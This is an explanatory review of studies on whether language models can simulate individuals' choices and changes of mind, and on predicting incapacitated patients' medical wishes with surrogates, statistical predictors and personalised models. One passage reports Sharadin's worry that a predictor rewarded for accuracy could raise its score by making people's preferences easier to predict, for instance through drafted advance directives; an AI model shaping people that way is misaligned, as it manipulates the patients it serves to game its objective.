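There is some sign of progress on hyper-rationality. Zhang and Ma checked whether twins reproduced 16 known effects in human judgement, many of them errors. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, while the other five models reproduced between 5 and 7. But it ranked fourth of the six in overall accuracy at predicting each person's answers. The best models available at the end of 2026 are stronger than any in these studies and may do better at both tasks.

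## Can a language model simulate a person changing their mind?

Even if a digital twin correctly predicts that the health plan user will ask for plan A, the assistant also needs to know what this user would ask for after learning about the $4,000 medicine. This is harder to predict, and a model that is good at the first prediction can be bad at the second.

Suppose 100 users choose between options A and B, then choose again after an assistant tells them what their care will cost. Sixty choose A both times, 25 choose B both times, and 15 switch from A to B. A model that repeats each user's first choice predicts 85 of the second choices correctly but misses all 15 users who changed their minds.

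*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compares how well language models predict people's answers with how well they predict the effect of a message on those answers. Three small language models simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes. The models predicted people's answers about as well as simple statistical models, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24. But their errors in predicting how much each message changed the answers were about twice as large. Across countries, accuracy on answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy on effects. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best reproduced people's answers, the predicted effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

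Beliefs also predicted actions more strongly in the models' simulations than in real people. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking climate-friendly action was 0.11 among the real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in one model's simulations, depending on the prompt. A simulated user who accepts that plan B costs less over the year may likewise choose it when the real user would not.

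### How to simulate a change of mind

The usual procedure copies the before-and-after experiments that researchers run on people:

1. The researcher describes a real person to the model, using facts such as age, income and party.
2. The model answers a question as that person.
3. The model reads the information the real person received, or discusses the question with other simulated people.
4. The model answers the question again.
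5. The researcher subtracts the first answer from the second and compares this shift with the shift among real people.

Researchers also have to decide whether the model sees its first answer, or the real person's, before it gives its second. This choice greatly affects the results.

### America in One Room

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) applied the procedure to America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered US voters. They described each voter with 13 demographic facts. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 10, read a balanced policy briefing, and answered again without seeing their first answers. GPT-5.1 simulated all 526 voters on 72 questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated them on 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each simulated 100 voters on the same 20.

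The models did worst on five statements about people who support the other party, such as "They just don't know enough." A negative shift on these statements means hostility fell.

| Who answered | Average shift in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction for simulated Democrats, Republicans and independents, so a bias towards one party doesn't explain the result. It did much better on the 47 policy questions, where its average shift was within about 0.04 points of the average human shift. It still moved in the wrong direction on 12 of them.

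Wali and Tayyab say that three of the models overshot the human shift by a factor of five to seven. That factor is probably too high, because one of the five statements, that the other side has good reasons, is favourable. People's agreement with it rose by 1.01 points after the poll, and the average counts this as a rise in hostility. Reverse-scoring that statement changes the human shift to −0.62 and Gemini's to −1.31, so Gemini overshot by a factor of about two. GPT-5.1's shift stays at about +0.5, so the scoring does not explain its error.

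The averages also obscure most of the change in individuals' answers. People's answers to these five statements moved by an average of 2.09 points regardless of direction, about ten times the net shift of −0.21, because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. This fits the reordering that Goyal and colleagues found in other deliberative polls. A model could therefore match the group's average exactly by moving everyone slightly, and still be wrong about nearly everyone.

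Wali and Tayyab made one individual-level comparison, which covered the cases where both a real voter and GPT-5.1's version of that voter changed their answer to one of the five statements. On average, the two moved in opposite directions 52.6% of the time, so the simulation predicted the direction about as well as a coin toss.

### The irrelevant briefing

To find out what caused the shifts, Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta and the rules of chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's simulations. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the political content had triggered the rise in hostility in GPT-5.1's simulations.

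These models' answers also change a lot after an irrelevant briefing, in this case an article about pasta. Subtracting that shift as a control leaves an effect of +1.25 for GPT-5.1 and −0.61 for Gemini. The irrelevant article accounts for more than half of Gemini's apparent change of mind. A developer who simulates the health plan user before and after a briefing needs the same control, because some simulated users might switch to plan B after reading any text.

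Wali and Tayyab attribute this to "self-sycophancy", in which a model follows a stereotype of the person it is playing instead of working through the information. For example, a simulated Republican who has just read about immigration gives the answer that fits a caricature of a Republican thinking about politics. Similarly, a simulated "cautious 58-year-old" might switch to plan B after reading any text about insurance, whatever it said about prices.

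Wali and Tayyab's main evidence is how the simulated partisans changed when the statements named the parties. GPT-5.1's became harsher about the other party (+0.24) and much kinder about their own (−1.09), while Gemini's became kinder about the other party (−0.34) and harsher about their own (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab attribute these changes to a stereotype of party loyalty. GPT-5.1's results fit that stereotype, but growing harsher about one's own party, as Gemini's partisans did, seems like the opposite of loyalty. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a stereotype from other associations a model may have learned in training.

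The comparison with people is also uneven because the real voters discussed the issues in moderated groups and heard competing experts, while the models only read. Wali and Tayyab also disabled GPT-5.1's reasoning and had the models reply with a single number. When asked to reason step by step, Gemini no longer moved in the wrong direction on any of the five statements, but it still overshot by nearly as much as before. Adding a simulated group discussion reduced GPT-5.1's errors of direction but made Gemini overshoot much more.

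### Simulated citizens who never hear one another

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated people who change their minds in a discussion are influenced by the other speakers. They tested six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They created 640 simulated South Koreans and asked each to choose between two positions on eight questions about the environment and the country's low birth rate.

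The simulated citizens' starting opinions were already inaccurate: the share choosing a position differed from the share in national surveys by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6-sol's answers were also far too uniform. On housing policy, 98% of its simulated citizens chose the same position, compared with 53% of real ones.

Jang and colleagues then ran a three-round discussion among six simulated citizens, three on each side, with each speaking once per round. The transcripts looked like real deliberation. Participants responded to one another and gave reasons for both sides, and between 35% and 50% of them changed position.

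In the control, each of the six participants saw only its own earlier statements. The rooms ended with nearly the same split as they did after a discussion. On housing, GPT-6-sol's rooms finished with an average of 5.70 participants on one side after a discussion and 5.55 without one. For five of the six models, the average difference across questions was less than half a participant per room.

The likely reason is that participants drifted back to the answer the model usually gives. The rooms began evenly split only because Jang and colleagues had selected enough dissenters, and the rooms mostly ended on the side that the large majority of simulated citizens had initially chosen. The other participants mattered most on the one question where GPT-6-sol's citizens were initially divided, which was whether to protect the environment through stricter penalties or voluntary effort.

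Jang and colleagues could also stop most of the movement with one line of text. When they told GPT-6-sol's simulated participants at the start of the discussion which position they supported, the share who changed sides fell from 48% to 0%. In the other five models, it fell from between 40% and 49% to between 1% and 15%. This is a serious problem for anyone simulating the health plan user. The simulated user may stay with plan A or move to B depending on whether the developer includes "You want plan A" in the prompt, even when the facts are the same.

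### The Shin-Kori poll, stage by stage

Jang and colleagues also compared the models with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion.

For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants from real people's records in the first survey. They chose the records to match the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age, and described each person by age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants answered the question, read short summaries of both sides, answered again, and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who took a side favoured resuming construction.

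| Who answered | Before information | After information | After discussion | After three rounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

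Information slightly raised the panel's support for resuming construction, but it lowered support in five of the six models. Two of those five, GPT-6-luna and Qwen, came close to the panel's 59.3% in the second survey because they had started too high and then fell when the panel's support rose. Anyone who checked only that survey would have judged them accurate. Discussion barely changed the real panel's figure, but all six models ended with a majority for halting construction.

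The bigger change in the real panel was that people made up their minds. The undecided share fell from 35.8% before they received information to 3.3% by the end. When Jang and colleagues gave the models an undecided option, between 11% and 67% of simulated participants chose it at the start and between 0% and 27% at the end.

Telling simulated participants the real person's first answer brought the final figures closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%. But the simulated participants were mostly repeating the answer in the prompt. When that answer contradicted the one a participant had given after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% ended up agreeing with the prompt, depending on the model.

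The stated source of an argument also mattered more than it should in a simulation of careful thought. Jang and colleagues showed each simulated participant an argument against its current position and varied only the label giving the argument's source. Among GPT-6-sol's participants, 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own earlier statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant.

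These results may partly reflect the simple setup. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, gave them five facts about each person and replaced the study materials with two summaries of about 340 Korean characters. The poll's organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether any simulated participant changed their views as the real one did. And like America in One Room, Shin-Kori was about politics, where models may have unusually strong stereotypes and leanings. Both may be weaker when the choice is between health plans.

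### Comparing simulations with individuals

A few studies compare each person's actual change of mind with a simulated one. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then answered again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted each person's second answer from their demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and actual first answer.

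Five of the six models had no significant tendency to err in one direction. But the six models' predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5 Mini was off by 0.82 points for the typical person, but its errors cancelled out, so it predicted the average answer almost exactly. People often kept their first answer and made larger changes when they did change it, while the models made small changes more often.

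The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. An assistant would use such a prediction to judge whether the user would care more about the yearly total or the risk of a $6,000 bill.

All six models failed to predict a person's second answer when they weren't given the person's real first answer. An assistant can easily give the model that first answer, because the user has just asked for plan A. But Jang and colleagues' results suggest that the model may then stick with A, so the developer still has to check that the simulated user changes plans about as often as real users do.

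Reasoning alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 341 people who rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. Half of the 12 models reasoned before answering. The models generally changed their answers more than people did, and their changes correlated only weakly with those of the individuals they simulated. Eleven of the 12 also moved towards other people's ratings more consistently than the real participants did. These were open models that researchers can run on their own computers, so stronger reasoning models may do better.

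In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) studied a case closer to the $4,000 medicine, in which people learn one fact that may correct a mistaken belief. In the original experiment, Americans learned that 79% of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulated about 4,000 of the participants, using the answers each had given before learning this.

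The fact raised real people's estimates of how many others support climate action by 0.351 standard deviations on average, but it raised the estimates of the people Sonnet simulated by only 0.065, about a fifth as much. Sonnet partly predicted whose estimates would change more. People who had underestimated support by more also changed their estimates by more, and this relationship was nearly as strong in the simulation as in the real data. Sonnet's predicted changes were too small, while Gemini's on America in One Room were too large, so a developer can't correct every simulation by shrinking the predicted changes.

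### Predicting the average effect of an experiment

Models do much better at predicting how a message will affect people on average. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and it was at least as accurate as human forecasters.

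The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone does not explain it. It was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of expert forecasters. GPT-4 also systematically exaggerated the effects, by about a factor of two according to Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study.

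Shao and colleagues reanalysed 156 of the main comparisons in these experiments and found that GPT-4's prediction was reliably within 0.20 standard deviations of the real effect in 58 of them. Predicting no effect every time would have succeeded in 72, because many of the real effects were small. But after the researchers scaled GPT-4's predictions down to correct for the exaggeration, their squared error was 66% lower than that of always predicting no effect. GPT-4's predictions therefore contain some information about which messages work, even if matching small effects is weak evidence of it.

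There is similar evidence for discussions. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that simulated participants changed their answers in the same direction as human participants in three foreign-policy experiments, some of which involved groups. The simulated changes could still be too large or too small.

Even an accurate average is little help in predicting one person's revised choice. Suppose a model correctly predicts that learning the price of their medicine will raise the share of users who choose plan B from 30% to 50%, and that nobody will switch from B to A. Then 20 of every 70 users who first chose A will switch. If the model can't tell which ones, it can only give each of the 70 a 29% chance of switching. Its best guess for each is therefore that they will stay with A, which is wrong for the 20 who switch.

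To find those 20, the model has to predict how the effect differs between people, which is a known weakness. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4's correlations were low in the 2024 study when it predicted how effects differ by traits such as gender and ethnicity. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

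A model may be able to predict average effects without detailed knowledge of individuals. When Park and colleagues simulated five experiments, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.91 to 0.94, whether the model had each person's interview or only a brief persona. Five experiments are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the view that general knowledge of how people respond is enough to predict an average effect.

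Training a model on human choices might also help. Centaur, which was trained on choices from psychology experiments, reproduces many known findings about how people think and decide. In many such experiments, people choose repeatedly and adjust to the results, so Centaur has probably learned something about how choices change with experience. But learning which button pays more is quite different from reconsidering an insurance plan after reading about a deductible. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, the fine-tuned Qwen model, which had similar training, also did no better than the average answer.

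An assistant can still use average effects as a starting probability. If a model predicts that showing yearly totals changes many people's choices and that showing a list of covered hospitals changes almost nobody's, a developer can test the totals on real users first. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to identify treatments worth trying on people.

### Arguments the user has not considered

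Jang and colleagues think simulated deliberation could instead bring up arguments for people to examine. Their simulated citizens were good at producing these. In the discussions simulated with GPT-6-sol, participants gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first statements and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides.

For the health plan user, an assistant could simulate several people in similar circumstances discussing the two plans. One might point out that the manufacturer offers a discount on the medicine, another that the user may change jobs in June, and a third that a $6,000 bill in January is harder to pay than $120 a month. The assistant would check the facts and show the user the points that apply. It would not need to predict how the user will weigh them, because the user can read them and choose again.

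Nobody has yet tested how well this works. Jang and colleagues had surveys of people's opinions but no record of the arguments people find important, so they couldn't measure which arguments the simulations missed. The discussion may be unnecessary, since participants who never saw one another's words justified their positions at least as well as those who did. A developer might get an equally good list by asking one model for the best reasons on each side. Either way, the assistant has to decide which arguments to show, and Pohl and colleagues' results suggest it should not rely on a simulation to pick the one this user would find convincing.

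## How well can the choices of patients who cannot speak be predicted?

An unconscious patient can't read the arguments for each option and choose again. If they left no instructions, someone else has to estimate what they would have chosen and act on the estimate. Hospitals can't avoid this problem, so medical researchers have studied it in practice for longer than AI researchers have.

A surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for the patient. In many countries, surrogates are supposed to follow a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a "counterfactual question", about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if they could, and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. The question is about an informed choice, one the patient would make knowing about the stroke, the breathing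 machine and the odds of waking up. The real patient never knew these things while they could still choose.

An advance directive records which treatments a person would want if they could no longer decide. But many people never complete one, and no directive covers every situation (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). In those cases, most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate.

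### How often surrogates are right

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate chose correctly, so they test surrogates on patients who can still speak. The patient reads an imaginary scenario and says which treatments they would want, and the surrogate separately predicts the answers. In one scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months they seem unlikely to wake. The patient says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops.

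*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006), the standard review, combined 16 studies with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

The evidence on whether discussion helps is more mixed than that result suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median accuracy of 71% and lists two small studies from the 1990s in which surrogates predicted more accurately if they had talked with the patient or heard the patient talk about their values. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites research in which the only effect of discussion was that surrogates were less likely to answer that they didn't know. If that is typical, discussion makes surrogates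 more confident but not more accurate.

Surrogates may also let their own wishes affect their predictions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. It also suggests that some errors occur because partners differ in how much risk they would accept.

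A figure like 68% means little without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, which is higher than the review's figure. But most patients gave the same answers, and the published counts for three of the four scenarios show that guessing the most common answer for every patient would have been right more often than the surrogates were.

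| Choice after a stroke | Surrogates correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or joining a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

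In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug. At those rates, patients and surrogates would agree about 95% of the time by chance, so their 96% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. In the fourth scenario, about a different type of trial, kappa was −0.02, no better than chance. The surrogates knew what people in general want after a stroke, but hardly anything about how their own patients differed.

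### Predictions from similar people

If surrogates mostly know what people in general want, statistics might predict a patient's choice as well as they do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this in 2007 with a rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise.

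The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Some scenarios gave no odds, only phrases such as "unlikely", so the researchers had to decide whether each phrase meant above or below 1%. Even so, a one-sentence rule about Americans in general was about as accurate as people who had often known the patient for decades.

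The rule ignores age, religion and everything else about the patient. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and ask what they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with a similar background would want. This resembles the informed-proxy method that political scientists use, except that the people surveyed need not be well informed.

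Critics object that such a prediction doesn't respect the patient as an individual. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares using one to sentencing an offender partly on the reoffending rate of their race (*Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*). More accurate statistics would not answer this objection, because it is about the reasons behind a prediction.

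### Machine learning on survey answers

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running European study of ageing. The model predicted whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One version used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added the person's own preferences on related matters.

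All three versions were more accurate than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* analysed 1,430 people from the Swiss part of the same study and found that 58.6% wanted CPR. Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore be right about 59% of the time, though the two samples aren't identical. The model makes roughly 12 more correct predictions per 100 people than this guess would, and still gets 29 wrong. That is a real improvement, but it covers only one yes-or-no question, and a predictor for hospitals would need to handle many others.

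### A model of the patient's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds to the objection about individuality by proposing the P4, a language model fine-tuned on data about one patient to be, in effect, their digital twin. The data could be the patient's emails, social media posts and browsing history, or their answers to questions about imaginary treatments. A doctor would describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would want, but the patient could no longer correct a wrong answer.

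In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet finished and formally tested a prototype, so their case for its accuracy is indirect. They point to Starke's model and to the interview-based agents that Park and colleagues built, and argue that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

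That comparison doesn't work. The agents' 85% is a normalized score. The share of survey answers they got right was about 68% at best, roughly the same as the surrogates' share in the 2006 review. (The questions were quite different, so the match is a coincidence, but it gives no reason to expect a large advantage.)

### GPT-4's predictions of treatment choices

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions, each a choice between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 then predicted the patient's answers to 20 new questions of the same kind and got 70.5% right. It got 69.9% right when the researchers picked the 28 examples at random.

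The researchers generated the 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, so the choices reflect realistic priorities, but no real person made those choices. Cheng and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but no surrogate answered these questions. The predictions also drew on 28 of each patient's answers to nearly identical questions, which relatives don't get to see.

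Accuracy rose from 53% with five examples, barely better than a coin toss, to 64% with ten, and then levelled off as more were added.

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), by the same team, reports higher figures for kidney transplants. Each of 605 patients, again synthetic, made six choices between two kidneys that differed in how long they would work and how long the patient would wait. GPT-4 predicted one of each patient's choices from the others.

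| Earlier choices GPT-4 saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% |
| 5 | 80.0% |

Seeing five of a person's earlier choices instead of one raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. A single choice reveals very little about a person, so most of the accuracy probably came from knowing what nearly everyone wants from a kidney. The study doesn't report the accuracy of predictions made without any earlier choices, which would show whether this is right.

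With real people, examples in the prompt may help even less. Dickerson and colleagues gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and found little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to pick a patient, so the decisions contained enough information for useful predictions, but the language models didn't use it.

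### Training on medical dilemmas

This suggests training a model on a person's decisions instead of only showing it those decisions. While still well, the patient answers a series of medical dilemmas, such as whether they would accept a feeding tube for a small chance of going home. The developer trains the model to reproduce these answers and tests it on dilemmas it hasn't seen. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a "patient co-pilot" planned at the National University of Singapore's medical school, would similarly use structured scenarios to learn how someone weighs longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others.

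A convincing test of this approach would need many patients. Suppose 12 patients each answer five new dilemmas and the system predicts 48 of the 60 answers correctly, or 80%. If all 60 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. But one patient's answers tend to be related, since someone who refuses a breathing machine will often refuse a feeding tube too. If the system got each patient's answers all right or all wrong, the margin would be about 23 points. The test should also include a predictor that always gives the most common answer to each dilemma, because the stroke results show how well such a predictor can do.

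Training a model on a person's answers to dilemmas also depends on those answers being stable. In the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, many people kept changing how they weighed the same features, and their answers were the hardest to predict. A model trained on answers from a single session may learn opinions that the person holds only briefly.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the P4 fails whatever the patient's data contain. In the paper's example, a patient called Alice is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed for the rest of her life. She left no advance directive.

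Suppose that a month before the crash, Alice told a close friend in a long online conversation that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 trained on her messages correctly predicts that she would refuse life support, but she had already told her friend as much, and her family could learn more from reading that message. They would see that it was recent, serious and addressed to someone she trusted, details that fine-tuning would discard.

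If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 still produces an answer from patterns that the underlying model learned from other people's writing. The answer may be in Alice's own style, and her family could easily mistake it for evidence of her wishes. A population-based predictor also relies on information about other people, but with that predictor the reliance is obvious.

Most people's records contain conflicting views. If Alice spent years telling her family that withdrawing life support was a sin, and recently confided doubts to a friend, a model trained on her records will tend to repeat the view that appears more often. Earp and colleagues suggested giving more weight to important sources in training, but that wouldn't help here because both views come from private conversations.

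The warning about missing evidence is the strongest part of this argument. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins' answers were, on average, closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they modeled. A developer could check for this by asking the model the same question without Alice's data. If the answer stays the same, her data probably contributed little, and her family should be told this.

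The claim that a P4 is unnecessary whenever evidence exists is weaker, because evidence comes in degrees. Suppose Alice's record contains five independent remarks, such as one about a grandmother's nursing home or one about her dislike of being helped, and each multiplies the odds that she would refuse life support by 1.5. Starting from even odds, one remark raises the probability of refusal to 60%, which is too low to decide on, but all five raise it to 88% (1.5⁵ is about 7.6, and 7.6 ÷ 8.6 is 0.88). A model that combined the remarks well would therefore provide stronger evidence than any single remark. Present evidence makes it doubtful that language models can do this, but experiments are needed to find out.

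Marchegiani accepts in a note that how accurate a P4 can be without direct evidence is an empirical question, and that there would be a case for using one that was more accurate than surrogates. Its advantage would have to be large enough to justify the loss of transparency. The advantage needed depends on whether relatives care more about getting the right answer or about seeing the reasons for it.

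### Retrieving what the patient said

Marchegiani's alternative is the Patient Preference Retriever, which searches the patient's record and shows their own statements. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The system divides the patient's messages, posts and other records into passages and labels each with its date and source.
2. It converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
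3. A language model turns the doctor's question into two opposite statements, one accepting the treatment and one refusing it.
4. The system finds the passages whose vectors are closest to each statement.
5. The family and doctors read these passages word for word, sorted into those for and against treatment, and decide what they show.

The retriever can correctly return nothing if Alice's record is empty. When the record is mixed, her family sees both her years of religious conviction and her recent doubts.

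Retrieval still involves interpretation. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, but many donors want every effort made to save them first. The search could also put a remark on the wrong side, because "I'd want to be kept alive" and "I'd never want to be kept alive" concern the same subject and may have similar vectors. The family can catch such mistakes if they are shown the original passage and read it carefully.

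Loss of privacy is a more serious problem. A search for remarks about illness might show Alice's parents a message about an affair, or something a friend told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

Prediction and retrieval can also be combined. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that explains its predictions, for example by citing an email in which the patient said they would never want to live in a certain condition. A fine-tuned model might misquote or invent the email. If the system first retrieved the email and gave it to the model with its date, the family could check both the email and what the model inferred from it. Nobody has yet compared prediction, retrieval and the combination on the same patients.

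Retrieval has fewer drawbacks for a living user. If the health plan user once wrote, "I'd rather pay more each month than get a shock in January," an assistant could show them the sentence and ask whether it still holds.

### Unstable predictions

Sharadin raises a different technical problem. A language model's answer can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the patient, such as politeness, punctuation and word choice. If "Would she want CPR?" gets a yes and "Should we attempt CPR, given her wishes?" gets a no, it is unclear which answer is the model's prediction. Fine-tuning can change which wordings work best, so a developer might have to search for a suitable wording again for every patient's model. There are also many reasonable ways to build a P4. They might give different answers, and doctors would have no principled way to choose between them.

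Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test many wordings systematically and combine the answers, and that the way a question is put also sways people. Both points are fair, but they concern consistency. A model that predicts refusal under each of 50 wordings is consistent, but it may be giving the most common answer every time. Averaging over wordings removes some noise but adds no information about the patient. The number of possible designs is a harder problem, and probably the only way to settle it is to compare their accuracy on many real patients.

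Sharadin also doubts that a system trained to predict the next word should be expected to predict medical wishes, any more than a climate model should. The comparison goes too far, since language models do predict people's answers somewhat better than chance. But Earp and colleagues need more accuracy than that, and for now they adopt another commentator's answer, "let's build them and find out".

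Sharadin's moral objection is that a system rewarded for accurate predictions can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict. It can't do this to someone who is already unconscious. The danger is greater when a P4 drafts an advance directive for a healthy person to approve, a use that Earp and colleagues welcome. In the card-trick experiments, people defended choices they had never made, so many might sign whatever the model drafted.

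### When the patient's own answer is uninformed

All the accuracy figures for surrogates and for Starke's model measure predictions against the preferences people stated while they could still speak. Those people may have been mistaken about the treatment. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports a survey of older Swiss adults, who said whether they would want CPR and estimated how likely a 70-year-old given CPR was to survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Those who overestimated survival were more likely to want CPR.

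Optimism about surviving CPR is only correlated with wanting it, and optimistic people might want CPR even if they knew the odds. But suppose that 59 of 100 people say they want CPR, and 15 of those 59 would refuse it if they knew how few patients survive. A predictor that matched all 100 stated answers would score 100% but be wrong about what 15 people would choose if informed. A predictor that got every informed choice right would score only 85% against the stated answers.

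Developers therefore have to decide what to predict. In a post on a BMJ blog, the developers of a planned resuscitation tool say this quickly became difficult. They could train the tool to predict the instruction in the patient's file, what the patient would have wanted, or what the patient and doctor would have agreed on after discussing it. Hospital records contain the instruction, but the other two are closer to an informed choice.

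Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should aim for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen otherwise. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an intravenous drug while awake, but that is no reason to withhold it once they are unconscious. This is Harsanyi's distinction between manifest and true preferences. It makes the usual test, which compares predictions with what patients said, a poor one, because a P4 that correctly set aside the fear of needles would be scored as wrong.

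Illness can also change what people want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. Some of them may have learned what life with a disability is like, which no survey of healthy people can capture.

Researchers could partly fix this problem by telling people the survival rates and likely outcomes before they answer the dilemmas, as doctors do with decision aids, and checking that they understood. The cancer and kidney studies come closest to this, because each question stated what the options offered, but their patients were synthetic. A model trained on answers from real people briefed this way would learn from choices made with knowledge of the odds.

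## How can an estimate be checked when the true answer is never observed?

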